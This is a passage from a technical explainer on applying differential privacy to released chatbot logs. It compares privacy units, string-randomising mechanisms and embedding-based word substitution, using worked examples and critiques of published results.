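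Group privacy can also turn protection for single actions, such as "liking" a web page, into nearly user-level protection. At ε = 0.001 per action, a person with at most 1,000 actions gets a guarantee similar to ε = 1 for the whole user. This is somewhat weaker than user-level privacy because observers may find out who the heavy users are. Facebook used this conversion when it released web-address data, and chose the noise so that about 99% of users had nearly user-level protection. Kifer and colleagues call this a principled compromise, but caution that in some settings the remaining users are the ones who most need privacy.

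Chatbots may well be such a setting. The 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied for signs of delusion had exchanged an average of about 20,600 messages each. An ε of 0.001 per message would add up to about 21 per person, which is hardly any guarantee of privacy.

One remedy is to keep at most 1,000 messages from each user and then add enough noise to hide all of them at once. The results will under-represent heavy users. The company must also choose the limit in advance or estimate it with a private method, because a limit taken directly from the logs reveals something about them.

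User-level privacy protects an account rather than a person. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that somebody with two accounts may have ε = 2 instead of 1. A bigger gap is that other people's accounts can also contain information about that person. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob that she is getting divorced. Removing all Alice's messages leaves Bob's question about the custody of her children, which still reveals the divorce, and removing the whole conversation leaves Bob's later message to Charlie, which contains the news. Similarly, if the bus driver's wife asks a chatbot about his seizures from her own account, the protection for his account doesn't cover her messages. If five relatives have each mentioned his illness, group privacy still limits what the release reveals about it, but the bound is 5ε.

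### Protecting elements, or using a distance

User-level privacy may hide facts that nobody needs hidden, such as whether a person owns a phone. Asi, Duchi and Javidbakht (2019), in *Element Level Differential Privacy*, propose protecting any single fact about a user, however often it appears in their data. The designer sorts all possible data into clusters, such as one for each word. The distance between two users is the number of clusters in which their data differ, and two users are neighbours if that distance is at most 1.

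In their example, a user sends "Hello!" in 50 messages. If each message is protected separately, an output can be up to e^(50ε) times as likely for her as for an otherwise identical user who never says it. Element-level privacy lowers that limit to e^ε, as if she had said it once. If the elements are clustered by illness, all mentions of epilepsy in the driver's chats count as a single difference, though the snooper may still learn about the driver's job.

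Somebody has to define the clusters beforehand and remember to group "seizures" with "epilepsy". The proposal also suits word counts and model training better than released text, because a mechanism that replaces each token independently gives a snooper 50 separate draws for 50 mentions, which he can combine.

Metric differential privacy takes another approach and makes the permitted difference depend on how far apart two inputs are. It requires, for all inputs x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

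Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S],

where d is a distance that the designer chooses. If d is the Hamming distance, this is the inequality for tokens again. The idea is easiest to see with maps. As *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) explains, inputs close to each other should stay indistinguishable, while an adversary may tell distant ones apart. A phone app might learn that its user is in Paris but not in which street.

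For text, designers usually measure distance by how similar words are in meaning. Suppose "epilepsy" is at distance 0.5 from "seizures" and 3 from "asthma". At ε = 2, the permitted ratio is e^1, or 2.7, for the first pair and e^6, or about 400, for the second. This protects the driver well against a snooper who wants to know which of two similar words appeared in the chat, but very little against one who wants to know the disease.

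The value of ε also depends on the scale of the distances. If the designer multiplies every distance by ten and divides ε by ten, the mechanism is the same but its ε looks much better.

Mattern and colleagues object that the distance can conceal how ε grows with text length. The distance between two texts is commonly the sum of the distances between words in corresponding positions. They compare "Today I feel great" with "I feel great today", then add "and will get a coffee" after "great" in both sentences. Each pair differs only in the position of "today". Yet four positions differ in the short pair and nine in the long one, so the summed distance grows and the guarantee allows more leakage at the same ε. (The edit distance is 2 for both pairs, one deletion and one insertion.) They regard metric privacy as a relaxation of the guarantee. Restating an existing mechanism's guarantee as metric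 privacy changes what its designer promises but not the mechanism itself.

### Sentences against whole dialogues

Vu, Igamberdiev and Habernal (2024), in *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text*, tested the choice of unit by training translation models with a method that limits the influence of each training example and adds noise. In one set of runs an example was a sentence, and in the other a whole dialogue or speech session. The choice matters in customer-support chats when, for example, a customer gives his name and the agent repeats it in the next line, because a mechanism that protects each line separately leaves the name in two places.

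Grouping 13,380 training sentences from German–English support chats into dialogues left only 355 examples. At ε = 10, the sentence-level model still translated well, scoring 35 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The dialogue-level models scored poorly.

The researchers then attacked the models by guessing that a sentence had been in the training data whenever the model gave it a high probability. Against the sentence-level model at ε = 10, the attack correctly identified training sentences containing about 40% of the personal details in the sample. It identified none against the dialogue-level models.

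This is some evidence that the smaller unit leaves people more exposed, but the comparison is biased in favour of the larger one. The dialogue-level models had learned too little to leak much. The attack also used the sentence-level model's average error as its threshold for every model, which probably made the others look safer than they were. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack ignored links between sentences, which are the reason for using the larger unit. More data didn't solve the accuracy problem. They could not get a usable dialogue-level model under differential privacy even with 143,706 training documents of speeches from the European Parliament.

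They also could not use group privacy to extend the sentence-level guarantee to whole chats, because their training method has a failure margin δ. Covering k sentences multiplies δ by k × e^((k−1)ε). The longest support chat had 99 lines, and at ε = 1 that factor exceeds 10^44, so any realistic δ would be far above 1.

### Which relation covers a secret

A secret told to a chatbot is rarely just one token long. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) selected 13 secrets from the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company, to study how much language models memorise. Each secret was 10 to 40 tokens long and appeared in more than one training sample. A protected distance of five would not have covered even one appearance of any of them. If a user tells a chatbot a 40-token secret in 25 conversations, it takes up 1,000 tokens, and at ε = 1 per token the bound is again 1,000.

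Ideally, two logs would count as neighbours if one could be turned into the other by adding or removing a single secret wherever it occurs. Ponomareva and colleagues consider this unrealistic at present because software would have to recognise each secret and find where it begins and ends. In the bus driver's chat, even a person would be unsure whether "not safe to drive" is part of the secret.

Of the relations that a company can apply, user-level privacy comes closest, and Ponomareva and colleagues recommend it, or a larger unit, whenever possible. A company that releases randomised text should therefore state the total ε for a user as well as the ε for a token. If the mechanism treats tokens separately, the user's total is the per-token ε times the number of tokens the user has in the release. This total does not account for what the text lengths disclose. Stating more than one unit helps.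 For example, *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), which concerns private summaries of text collections, specifies for each experiment whether it protects a record or a user.

The company can reduce each user's total privacy loss by releasing only one conversation per user, which makes conversation-level and user-level privacy equivalent if each user has only one account. Auditors could still estimate how many conversations contain a known harm, after correcting for the under-representation of heavy users, but they could no longer follow a delusion or a plan from one conversation to the next.

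## Replacing words at random with the exponential mechanism

Once a company has decided how many token changes to hide, it needs a mechanism to randomise the log. The most direct design applies the exponential mechanism to whole strings. It can produce any string of the right length, but strings that resemble the original are more likely. Jones and colleagues published a first version in 2018, and Chen and colleagues published a fuller one in 2022.

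### Scoring a whole text

As the score, Chen and colleagues use minus the Hamming distance, so a perfect copy scores 0 and each wrong token costs one point. If two originals differ in at most k positions, their distances to any given output also differ by at most k, so the score's sensitivity is k. For an original x and an output y, the general formula becomes

Pr[y] = exp(−ε d(x, y) / 2k) / Σ exp(−ε d(x, y′) / 2k),

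where d is the Hamming distance and the sum runs over all strings y′ of the same length. At ε = 2 and k = 1, each wrong token divides a string's probability by 2.7. At k = 10 it divides it by only 1.1, because the mechanism then has to hide larger differences.

No computer could run this the obvious way, by listing every string, working out its weight and drawing one. With m symbols and n positions there are m^n strings, which is about 3 × 10^70 for the bus driver's 15-token chat and a vocabulary of 50,000.

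### Drawing a distance first

Strings at the same distance from the original all have the same weight, and it's easy to count them. To make a string with ℓ errors, choose which ℓ positions are wrong and then one of m − 1 wrong symbols for each. That gives C(n, ℓ) × (m − 1)^ℓ strings, where C(n, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ positions out of n. Chen and colleagues therefore split the job in two. They first draw the number of errors ℓ with probability proportional to

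C(n, ℓ) × (m − 1)^ℓ × exp(−εℓ/2k),

and then draw one string uniformly from those with exactly ℓ errors.

Take the string "abc" over the alphabet {a, b, c}, with ε = 2 and k = 1.

| Wrong letters | Number of strings | Weight of each | Chance of drawing this distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 19% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 0.14 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.05 | 8% |

The true string is the most likely single output, but the output is more likely to have one wrong letter than none because six strings differ from the true one by one letter.

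For the second step, the researchers use an automaton, a machine that writes one symbol at a time and counts how many it has written and how many were wrong. Suppose the number of errors drawn was two. Before the machine writes anything, there are 12 ways to complete the sequence. If it writes "a", which is correct, both remaining letters must be wrong, which can happen in 2 × 2 = 4 ways. If it writes "b" or "c", it has made one error and needs one more in the two remaining places, which again gives 4 ways for each letter. It therefore writes each of the three letters with probability 4/12.

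Suppose it writes "b" first. Of the four ways to finish, two begin with the correct second letter "b", one with "a" and one with "c", so it picks the second letter with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If it writes "b" again, the last letter must be wrong, and it picks "a" or "b" with probability 1/2 each. So the string "bba" has probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12, as does each of the other eleven strings.

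The 2018 formula from Jones and colleagues breaks the privacy guarantee because it leaves out the count of strings at each distance. It also uses a different score, 1/(d + α) for a constant α, but that does not cause the failure. At ε = 0 the output must not depend on the original at all, but their formula makes every distance equally likely, so near-copies come out far too often. They randomised, for example, "american control conference 2019", which has 32 characters drawn from an alphabet of 16, so pure chance would get about two characters right. One of the outputs at ε = 0 was "tmerilan conmreliconf reeme na19", which has 22 right. The readable samples in the 2018 paper therefore do not show what differential privacy allows. The 2022 formula includes the count.

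### One coin for each token

When every string is a permitted output, nobody needs the automaton. The weight exp(−εd/2k) is a product with one factor for each position: 1 if the token is right and e^(−ε/2k) if it is wrong. The sum over all strings splits up in the same way and equals

(1 + (m − 1) e^(−ε/2k))^n.

The mechanism therefore randomises each token independently. It keeps a token with probability 1/(1 + (m − 1)e^(−ε/2k)) and otherwise replaces it with another token chosen uniformly at random. For "abc", each token is kept with probability 57.6%, so all three are kept with probability 0.576³, the 19% in the table.

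This is randomised response with m possible answers instead of two. A company could run it by tossing one biased coin for each token.

The factorisation also shows that the whole-string version uses only half its ε. *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019) notes that the 2 in the exponential mechanism's formula allows for a change in the sum in the denominator. Here that sum depends only on n, m, k and ε, so it is the same for every original of a given length. *Generalized Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2016) proves that in such cases the actual privacy loss is ε/2.

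Chen and colleagues also give a symbol-by-symbol version that doesn't have this problem. Let τ be the probability of keeping a token, so that each wrong token has probability (1 − τ)/(m − 1). Changing one token of the original can then change the probability of an output by a factor of at most τ(m − 1)/(1 − τ). For k changed tokens the factor is at most the k-th power of that. Setting this equal to e^ε and solving for τ gives

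τ = 1 / ((m − 1) e^(−ε/k) + 1).

The symbol-by-symbol version differs from the whole-string version only in using ε/k in place of ε/2k, so it achieves the same accuracy with half the ε. The paper recommends the whole-string version for data that already exists and the symbol-by-symbol version for data that arrives live. An AI company with stored logs might follow that advice and use twice as much ε with no benefit.

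For k = 1 no mechanism can keep more tokens than this, at least on average over the vocabulary. Let a(v) be the chance that some private mechanism outputs token v at a given position when the original there is v. Privacy then forces it to output v with probability at least e^(−ε)a(v) when the original is any other token. For one fixed original v′, the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, so

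a(v′) + e^(−ε) × (sum of a(v) over all other tokens v) ≤ 1.

Averaging this over every v′ shows that the mean of a is at most 1/((m − 1)e^(−ε) + 1), which is τ. A designer can still decide which wrong tokens the mechanism outputs, for example by choosing substitutes with a similar meaning.

Besides keeping tokens, another possible aim is to estimate how common each symbol is. *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) shows that this kind of randomised response is close to optimal for that purpose at large ε but not at small ε. k-RAPPOR does better at small ε, but it reports a noisy yes or no for every symbol in the alphabet, so an auditor would have no text to read.

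### How many tokens survive

The table uses a vocabulary of 50,000 and k = 1, the weakest useful setting.

| ε | Share of tokens kept | Kept in a 1,000-token conversation | Share kept by the whole-string version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.05 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 3 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 31% | 306 | 0.3% |
| 13 | 90% | 898 | 1.3% |
| 15 | 98% | 985 | 3.5% |

At ε = 1, which many people would call a reasonable guarantee, nineteen conversations out of twenty would not keep a single original token, because the vocabulary is so large. In the self-harm question, the mechanism chose between one true answer and one false one, and at ε = 1 it reported the true answer 73% of the time. Here it chooses between the original token and 49,999 others. The odds of keeping the original are e^ε to 49,999, which are even only when ε reaches ln 49,999, or about 10.8. Around that value, an increase of a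 few units in ε takes the text from almost entirely random to almost entirely intact.

Values of ε high enough to keep the text readable leave little privacy. If an attacker sees "epilepsy" at ε = 13 and had no idea beforehand which token was there, he can be 90% sure that it's the original, and surer still if he already suspected epilepsy.

A possible pair of outputs for the bus driver's chat, made up here to match the table, looks like this.

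- **Original:** "I have epilepsy and I drive a school bus" / "It is not safe to drive"
- **ε = 13:** "I have epilepsy and copper drive a school bus" / "It is lantern safe to drive"
- **ε = 10:** "walnut have Oslo and ledger violin a tariff comet" / "pixel is quartz safe meadow rope"

The ε = 13 version reveals the diagnosis but loses the one word that settles whether the advice was safe. This would be somewhat unlucky, since at ε = 13 there is a 9% chance that "epilepsy" survives without "not" and an 81% chance that both survive. At ε = 10, the chance that both survive is only 9%. The mechanism treats all tokens alike, so a useful word is no more likely to survive than a private one.

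The trade-off between privacy and tokens kept gets much worse as k grows, because τ depends only on the ratio ε/k. Keeping 90% of tokens requires ε = k × ln(9 × 49,999), or about 13 for each token the guarantee covers. That is 26 for k = 2, 195 for k = 15 (the driver's whole chat) and about 13,000 for k = 1,000, which covers every token of a fairly long conversation. If the company instead limits the total ε to 10 for k = 1,000, it keeps 0.002% of tokens, the same share as if it had picked every token uniformly at random.

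### Letting a language model repair the damage

Software can often guess a missing word from its neighbours, and by the post-processing property this does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026) rely on such guessing in *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, where they aim to hide private details in a prompt before it goes to a remote language model. They apply randomised response to each character, using 94 printable characters in place of a vocabulary, and ask the remote model to restore the text before doing its task.

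In their example, the model correctly restored "correspondence" from "cbrr/MpondenXe", but it produced "Halld" from "W_rlan", which was originally the name "Harlan". In tests on medical records and the Enron emails, the models restored the labelled personal details about as rarely as theory predicts for strings of random characters. They restored other words much more often. Private words are harder to restore because they are rarer, which leaves the model less information to infer them from, and not because the mechanism gives them extra protection.

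The formal guarantee is weak because ε adds up across letters, so a 14-letter word has 14 times the ε of one letter. The randomised "correspondence" kept 10 of its 14 letters. Keeping that share on average takes an ε of about 5.4 for each letter, or 76 for the word, whereas replacing whole tokens at ε = 13 would have kept the word intact 90% of the time. The model's poor guess protects "Harlan" here, but this is an experimental result for two models from 2024 (Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini). A snooper with a better model, or a list of the patients' names, might do better.

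Such repairs would help auditors less than they would help people who want a summary of their own email. The rare words that a model fails to restore may be the ones the auditor is looking for, such as the name of an unusual drug or the address of a hidden message board. A model can also fail to restore common words. In "It is lantern safe to drive", where "lantern" has replaced the original word, "not" and "quite" fit equally well. If the model filled in its best guess, the sentence would read fluently and the auditor could no longer see that a word had been replaced.

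### When some strings are forbidden

The automaton becomes useful when the output has to obey rules. Chen and colleagues tested theirs on a Markov chain built from traffic counts in Gainesville, Florida. In a Markov chain, each step depends only on the one before. This one has 43 states, each a street or part of one, and a car can only move between segments that connect, so randomising each position independently could produce an impossible route.

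With such rules, simply counting the strings at each distance no longer works. The researchers make the automaton also track the current street, count only the routes a car could drive, and sample exactly from the exponential mechanism over those routes. The factorisation and the argument for halving ε both fail, because the number of permitted routes near the original depends on the original route.

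They also adapt the symbol-by-symbol version. At each step it chooses only from the N streets that a car can reach from the last published street, and N replaces m in the formula for τ. The mechanism is much more likely to keep the true street when there are few options. With two reachable streets, ε = 5 and k = 1, it keeps the true one 99.3% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a token from a vocabulary of 50,000.

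One wrong turn can lead to others. If a car can't reach the true next street from the last published one, the mechanism chooses among the wrong streets at random. In one test at ε = 5, the published route began on the right street, and its fifth step had a 95% chance of being correct. In another, the route began on a street with no connection to the true next one, so the first step was certain to be wrong, and each of the next four was right only about 24% of the time.

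Ordinary conversation has few strict rules of this kind. People make typing errors, paste in code and switch languages, so almost any token can follow any other. Agents' logs suit such rules better because many of their commands must follow a fixed format. A company could forbid every output that breaks the format, but the release would then contain well-formed commands that the agent never ran. An investigator might well prefer commands that are obviously nonsense.

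### The permute-and-flip mechanism

In 2020 a better general method for private selection appeared. McKenna and Sheldon (2020), in *Permute-and-Flip*, go through the options in random order and toss a coin for each, with probability of heads

exp(ε(q − q*)/2Δ),

where q is the option's score and q* the best score of all. The first option to land heads wins. The best option always lands heads, so the process is certain to end. For the three kinds of harm with 50, 49 and 47 reports, at ε = 1, it chooses fraud 63% of the time, self-harm 28% and harassment 9%. The exponential mechanism gave 55%, 33% and 12%.

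The exponential mechanism is equivalent to drawing options at random and putting rejected ones back in the pile. Permute-and-flip improves on this by leaving rejected options out. McKenna and Sheldon proved that its expected error is never larger than the exponential mechanism's, and in tests with 1,024 options it was often close to half. Ding, Kifer and colleagues (2021), in *The Permute-and-Flip Mechanism is Identical to Report-Noisy-Max with Exponential Noise*, showed that permute-and-flip amounts to adding random noise from an exponential distribution to each score and picking the highest. They recommend it wherever feasible, but note that the exponential mechanism's simpler formula can help when there are too many options to list.

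Strings are such a case, and Benvenuti, Rao and Hale (2026) show how to handle them in *Differential Privacy for Symbolic Trajectories via the Permute-and-Flip Mechanism*. Their mechanism again draws the number of errors first and then uses the automaton, but it changes the probabilities of the first draw. They tested it on a 14-step route through Gainesville. At ε = 5, the expected number of wrong steps was 0.28, compared with 0.62 for the whole-string exponential mechanism, which they report as a reduction of up to 55%. The reduction was at least 25% for every ε above 3. At ε = 0.5, the expected number was 12.7 for both mechanisms.

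The 55% is slightly too good to be true. McKenna and Sheldon had never seen the error fall by more than half, and they left open whether it could. Their formula implies that it can't. If p_s is the probability of heads for option s, permute-and-flip chooses a non-best option r with probability

p_r × ∫₀¹ Π (1 − p_s u) du,

where the product runs over all the other options. For a given total of the p_s, the integral is smallest when all of them, except perhaps one, are 0 or 1. Even then it is at least half of 1/Σp, with the sum running over all options, and p_r/Σp is the exponential mechanism's probability for r. So every wrong option stays at least half as likely as before, and the expected error can't fall below half. The true reduction at ε = 5 is presumably a little under 50%, and numerical error may account for the rest.

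The gain disappears for conversation logs. Benvenuti and colleagues note that their mechanism's error approaches the older one's as strings get longer and alphabets larger. For a 1,000-token conversation with a vocabulary of 50,000, at a setting that keeps 90% of tokens, the search would accept a string after looking at fewer than one in 10^45 of the possibilities. A rejected string would almost never come up again, so excluding rejected strings makes no practical difference. The gain becomes noticeable only when the mechanism makes about one error or fewer in the whole conversation, which requires an ε of about 35 with k = 1.

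The choice between the two 2022 versions matters far more. For strings of 14 positions with 43 possible symbols and no forbidden strings, the whole-string mechanism makes 10.9 errors on average at ε = 5, while the symbol-by-symbol one makes 3.1. Benvenuti and colleagues compared their mechanism only with the whole-string version and left a symbol-by-symbol version of it for future work.

### Why insertions and deletions are harder

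All these mechanisms preserve the length of a text, so they don't hide an added "Hello". The natural remedy is to score outputs by minus the edit distance and allow outputs of any length, but this causes a problem with the sum in the denominator.

There are m^L strings of length L. If L is at least the length of the original, none of them is more than L edits away from it, so their weights add up to at least

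m^L × e^(−εL/2k) = (m e^(−ε/2k))^L.

If the number in brackets is 1 or more, these totals never shrink as L grows. The sum over all lengths is then infinite, and the formula doesn't define any probabilities. If it is below 1, the totals eventually fall like a geometric series and the sum is finite. The condition is therefore

ε > 2k × ln m,

which for a vocabulary of 50,000 is about 21.6 for k = 1 and 216 for k = 10.

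A maximum length makes the sum finite at any ε, but the output tends to fill up with random tokens. At ε = 10 and k = 1, each additional token multiplies the total weight by at least 50,000 × e^(−5), or about 337. If the company sets a limit of 100 tokens, the output for the driver's 15-token chat will almost always be exactly 100 tokens long, and at least 85 of those tokens will have no counterpart in the original.

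Chen and colleagues worried that outputs would be too short. With this score they rarely are, because there are 50,000 tokens to insert at a given point but only one way to delete a given token. A designer could correct the imbalance by giving every string of length L a starting weight of m^(−L). That would make the sum finite for any positive ε, but each true token would still have 49,999 possible substitutes, so no more of the original would survive.

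Sampling is harder too. In the automaton for substitutions, each path produces a different string, so counting paths is the same as counting strings. With deletions, "aab" can become "ab" by losing either its first or its second "a", so a machine that counts paths would count "ab" twice and make it too likely. The number of nearby strings also depends on the original. A single deletion can turn "aaa" into only one string but "abc" into three, so the argument for halving ε doesn't apply here either. Jones and colleagues had named efficient sampling as the main obstacle to using the full edit distance.

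Insertions are much easier to hide in counts than in text. *Edit-Neighboring Data Streams and Privacy under Continual Observation* (Andersson, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) studies a running total, such as the number of positive tests at a clinic, where one extra visitor may push everyone behind her back by one place. It proves that if the noise does not depend on the data, the error must grow at least roughly with the cube root of the number of time steps. It also presents a counter whose noise does depend on the data. This counter hides the shift with an error of the same order as that of ordinary private counters, which hide only a changed value.

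In a simulation with 10,000 steps, an attacker tried to detect whether someone had joined at the start. To limit the attacker to the same small advantage, two ordinary counters needed three and nine times as much error as the new one. But the new counter works by publishing only running totals, which contain far less information than a conversation.

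## Replacing words with others of similar meaning

Uniform replacement is as likely to turn "epilepsy" into "lantern" as into "seizures", so a wrong token usually has no connection to what the user meant. Most published word-level mechanisms try to favour words of similar meaning, which might let an auditor get the gist of a text even if most of its words had changed. These mechanisms generally offer metric differential privacy, which lets the output probabilities for two words differ more the further apart the words are. Researchers call the output sanitised text.

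### Noise on word embeddings

Oluwaseyi Feyisetan and colleagues published the mechanism that most others build on in 2020, and later papers often call it MADLIB. It relies on word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in space, typically with 50 to 300 coordinates. A program learns these points from a large collection of text and places words close together if they tend to occur in the same contexts. Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2024), in *A Collocation-based Method for Addressing Challenges in Word-level Metric Differential Privacy*, set out the steps for each word:

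1. Look up the word's point.
2. Draw a random shift z, with probability density proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the length of the shift, and add it to the point.
3. Output the word whose own point is nearest to the result.

In any given direction, a short shift is more likely than a long one, but a space with many dimensions has much more volume far from the starting point than near it. The average length of the shift in n dimensions is therefore n/ε. At ε = 10, the average is 5 for embeddings with 50 coordinates and 30 for embeddings with 300, so the same ε can change a text by very different amounts depending on the embedding.

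With 50-dimensional embeddings and ε = 10, Mattern and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.70 between original and sanitised film reviews, where 1 means the same meaning. Meisenbacher and colleagues measured 0.18 with 300 dimensions and the same nominal ε. The two studies also used different texts and embeddings of different scales, so the number of dimensions probably explains only part of the gap.

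Protection also varies from word to word. Arnold, Yesilbas and Weinzierl (2023), in *Guiding Text-to-Text Privatization by Syntax*, point out that even a small shift in a crowded region of the embedding space can replace a word with an irrelevant one, while an isolated word is likely to stay unchanged. If a rare surname or an unusual drug name is isolated, it is the least protected in practice.

Words that occur in the same contexts don't always mean the same thing. "Safe" and "dangerous" fit into many of the same sentences, so an embedding may place them close together. A small shift could then swap one for the other and reverse the advice to the bus driver. In an example from Arnold and colleagues, MADLIB replaced "before" with "1979".

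### Choosing from a list of candidates

SanText, CusText and TEM (the truncated exponential mechanism) don't add noise to a point. They apply the exponential mechanism to candidate words, with closer candidates scoring higher. In its simplest form, if x is the original word and d the distance between words, the probability of choosing y is

Pr[y] = exp(−ε d(x, y)/2) / Σ exp(−ε d(x, y′)/2),

where the sum runs over all the candidates y′.

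Suppose, as before, that "seizures" is at a distance of 0.5 from "epilepsy" and "asthma" is at 3. Suppose also that "migraine" is at 2 and the other 49,996 words in the vocabulary are all at 6.

| Output | Distance | ε = 2, only four candidates | ε = 2, whole vocabulary | ε = 10, whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| epilepsy | 0 | 56% | 0.8% | 92% |
| seizures | 0.5 | 34% | 0.5% | 8% |
| migraine | 2 | 8% | 0.1% | 0.004% |
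| asthma | 3 | 3% | 0.04% | under 0.001% |
| any other word | 6 | impossible | 98.6% | under 0.001% |

At ε = 2 the result depends mostly on the length of the list. Each unrelated word has a tiny weight, but there are so many of them that the mechanism almost always picks one. At ε = 10 the length hardly matters, because the mechanism nearly always returns "epilepsy" or "seizures", and either word reveals the condition.

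Limiting replacements to a short list weakens the guarantee. Suppose "epilepsy" can become only one of the four illnesses, and "pasta" only one of four foods. "Migraine" then has a probability of 8% if the user wrote "epilepsy" and 0 if she wrote "pasta". As with texts of different lengths, no ε can satisfy the definition when one of the two probabilities is 0. The guarantee can therefore hold only between words with identical lists. If the list for "asthma" included "bronchitis" but not "seizures", a snooper who saw "seizures" could rule out "asthma" as the original word. A designer could repair the guarantee by giving every word outside the list a small probability, but at a low ε those probabilities add up, and the result resembles the fourth column of the table.

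Some companies might accept the weaker privacy guarantee. At ε = 1, randomised response keeps the original word 48% of the time when it chooses among four words, compared with 0.005% when it chooses among 50,000. If the four words are illnesses, both the snooper and the auditor learn for certain that the user named one of them, which may be all the auditor needs to judge whether a reply was appropriate.

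Another way to keep text readable is to leave most of it unchanged. SanText+, an improved version of SanText, replaces only the words it treats as most sensitive, based on word frequencies in a reference collection. In *Privacy Guarantees for De-identifying Text Transformations*, Adelani, Davody and colleagues (2020) replaced only items such as names, places, organisations, dates and times with others of the same kind, in transcripts and commands. They trained classifiers on the altered text to recognise what a speaker wanted, and tested them on unaltered sentences. On commands to a voice assistant, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.5%. When they replaced the items with labels such as "LOCATION" instead, it fell to 54.1%.

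These classifiers presumably relied mostly on words that nobody had replaced. Such words would help an auditor too. For example, "It is not safe to drive" would remain unchanged because it contains no names or dates. But "epilepsy" and "school bus" would also remain unless the company listed them as sensitive.

The guarantee also depends on software that finds the sensitive words. Adelani and colleagues model its failures as chance. If it replaces each sensitive word with probability p, and chooses substitute t with probability π(t) whatever the original was, then

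ε = max over t of ln[(1 − p + p π(t)) / (p π(t))].

With p = 0.9 and 1,000 equally likely substitutes, this gives an ε of about 4.7. That figure is probably too optimistic, because real software doesn't fail at random. If it never recognises a particular surname, it exposes that surname every time.

### Grammar and authorship in the 2022 tests

Mattern and colleagues published the best-known criticism of these mechanisms in 2022. To measure damage to grammar, they ran MADLIB on 1,000 randomly chosen words and used a dictionary database to check whether each substitute could be the same part of speech (noun, verb, adjective or adverb) as the original. The part of speech changed for 17.3% of words at ε = 8 and 7.8% at ε = 10, which probably means a grammatical error about every thirteen words at ε = 10.

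Arnold and colleagues repeated the test with eleven word classes, including numerals and pronouns, and got a much worse result at ε = 10. They report 45.1%, but describe it in one place as the share of words whose class changed and in another as the share whose class survived. They attribute the difference from Mattern and colleagues' result to the larger number of classes. Arnold and colleagues also used embeddings with 100 coordinates, so if Mattern and colleagues used 50 here, as they did elsewhere, the average shift was twice as long in the repeated test.

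The more serious finding concerned authorship. A user's style can identify him even after his name is removed, and replacing words one for one leaves sentence length and word order intact. Mattern and colleagues took 10,000 film reviews from IMDb and 15,729 business reviews from Yelp, each set written by ten prolific authors. They trained one classifier to name the author and another to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The table gives the scores of the classifiers trained on sanitised text, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

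| ε | IMDb, author | IMDb, sentiment | Yelp, author | Yelp, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Original text | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

At every ε, a larger share of the author signal survived than of the sentiment signal. An attacker who had trained only on original reviews did far worse, scoring 0.28 instead of 0.90 on IMDb at ε = 10. But anyone who knows the mechanism can sanitise some text and train on that, so the higher score is the one to plan for. Finding one user among millions would be much harder than this test, in which the attacker chose among only ten people and had hundreds of reviews by each.

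Mattern and colleagues proposed paraphrasing whole sentences with a language model instead. On IMDb, this preserved slightly more of the sentiment than MADLIB did at ε = 8 (0.40 to 0.43) and revealed less to the attacker (0.62 to 0.66). The total ε still grew with the length of the output.

### Later improvements

Arnold and colleagues tried to make the output more grammatical. Their version finds the 20 words nearest to the shifted point and picks the closest one with the same word class as the original. At ε = 10, 81.4% of words kept their class. Language models trained on the resulting text averaged 60% on eight standard language tasks, compared with 55% for plain MADLIB and 81% for the original text.

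They acknowledge that matching the word class leaks information that their guarantee doesn't cover. The leak occurs because the method uses the original word again after adding the noise, so the post-processing property no longer applies. A snooper who sees a numeral can be fairly confident that the user typed a numeral.

Speed was another problem, since MADLIB has to search the whole vocabulary for the nearest point every time. In *1-Diffractor* (2024), Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes arrange the vocabulary in a single line. They start from a random word, add the nearest unused word, then the word nearest to that, and so on. To replace a word, the mechanism moves a random number of places along the line. The probability of moving x places is

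(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) × e^(−ε|x|).

At ε = 1, the word stays the same 46% of the time, and each of its two neighbours replaces it 17% of the time. The mechanism can also use several lines, built from different embeddings, and pick one of the results at random. It ran more than 15 times as fast as earlier mechanisms.

The distance d is now the number of places between two words in the line. If "asthma" is 20 places from "epilepsy", the permitted ratio at ε = 1 is e^20, or about 485 million. The words towards the end of the line are those left over after the others were placed, so neighbours there may have little in common.

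1-Diffractor also seemed to preserve far more meaning. Meisenbacher and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether sentences from film reviews were positive, a task where guessing gives about 50% accuracy. At ε = 1, the classifiers reached 85% accuracy with the best version of 1-Diffractor, compared with 53% for MADLIB, 51% for TEM and 90% for the original text. But the researchers warn that equal values of ε don't mean equal privacy here, because each mechanism measures distance differently.

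Their privacy tests suggest that preserving more meaning also weakened privacy. At ε = 1, a classifier trained only on original text could still identify a reviewer's gender from the sanitised text 71% of the time, compared with 74% from the original. The results of Mattern and colleagues suggest that an attacker who trained on sanitised text would do better.

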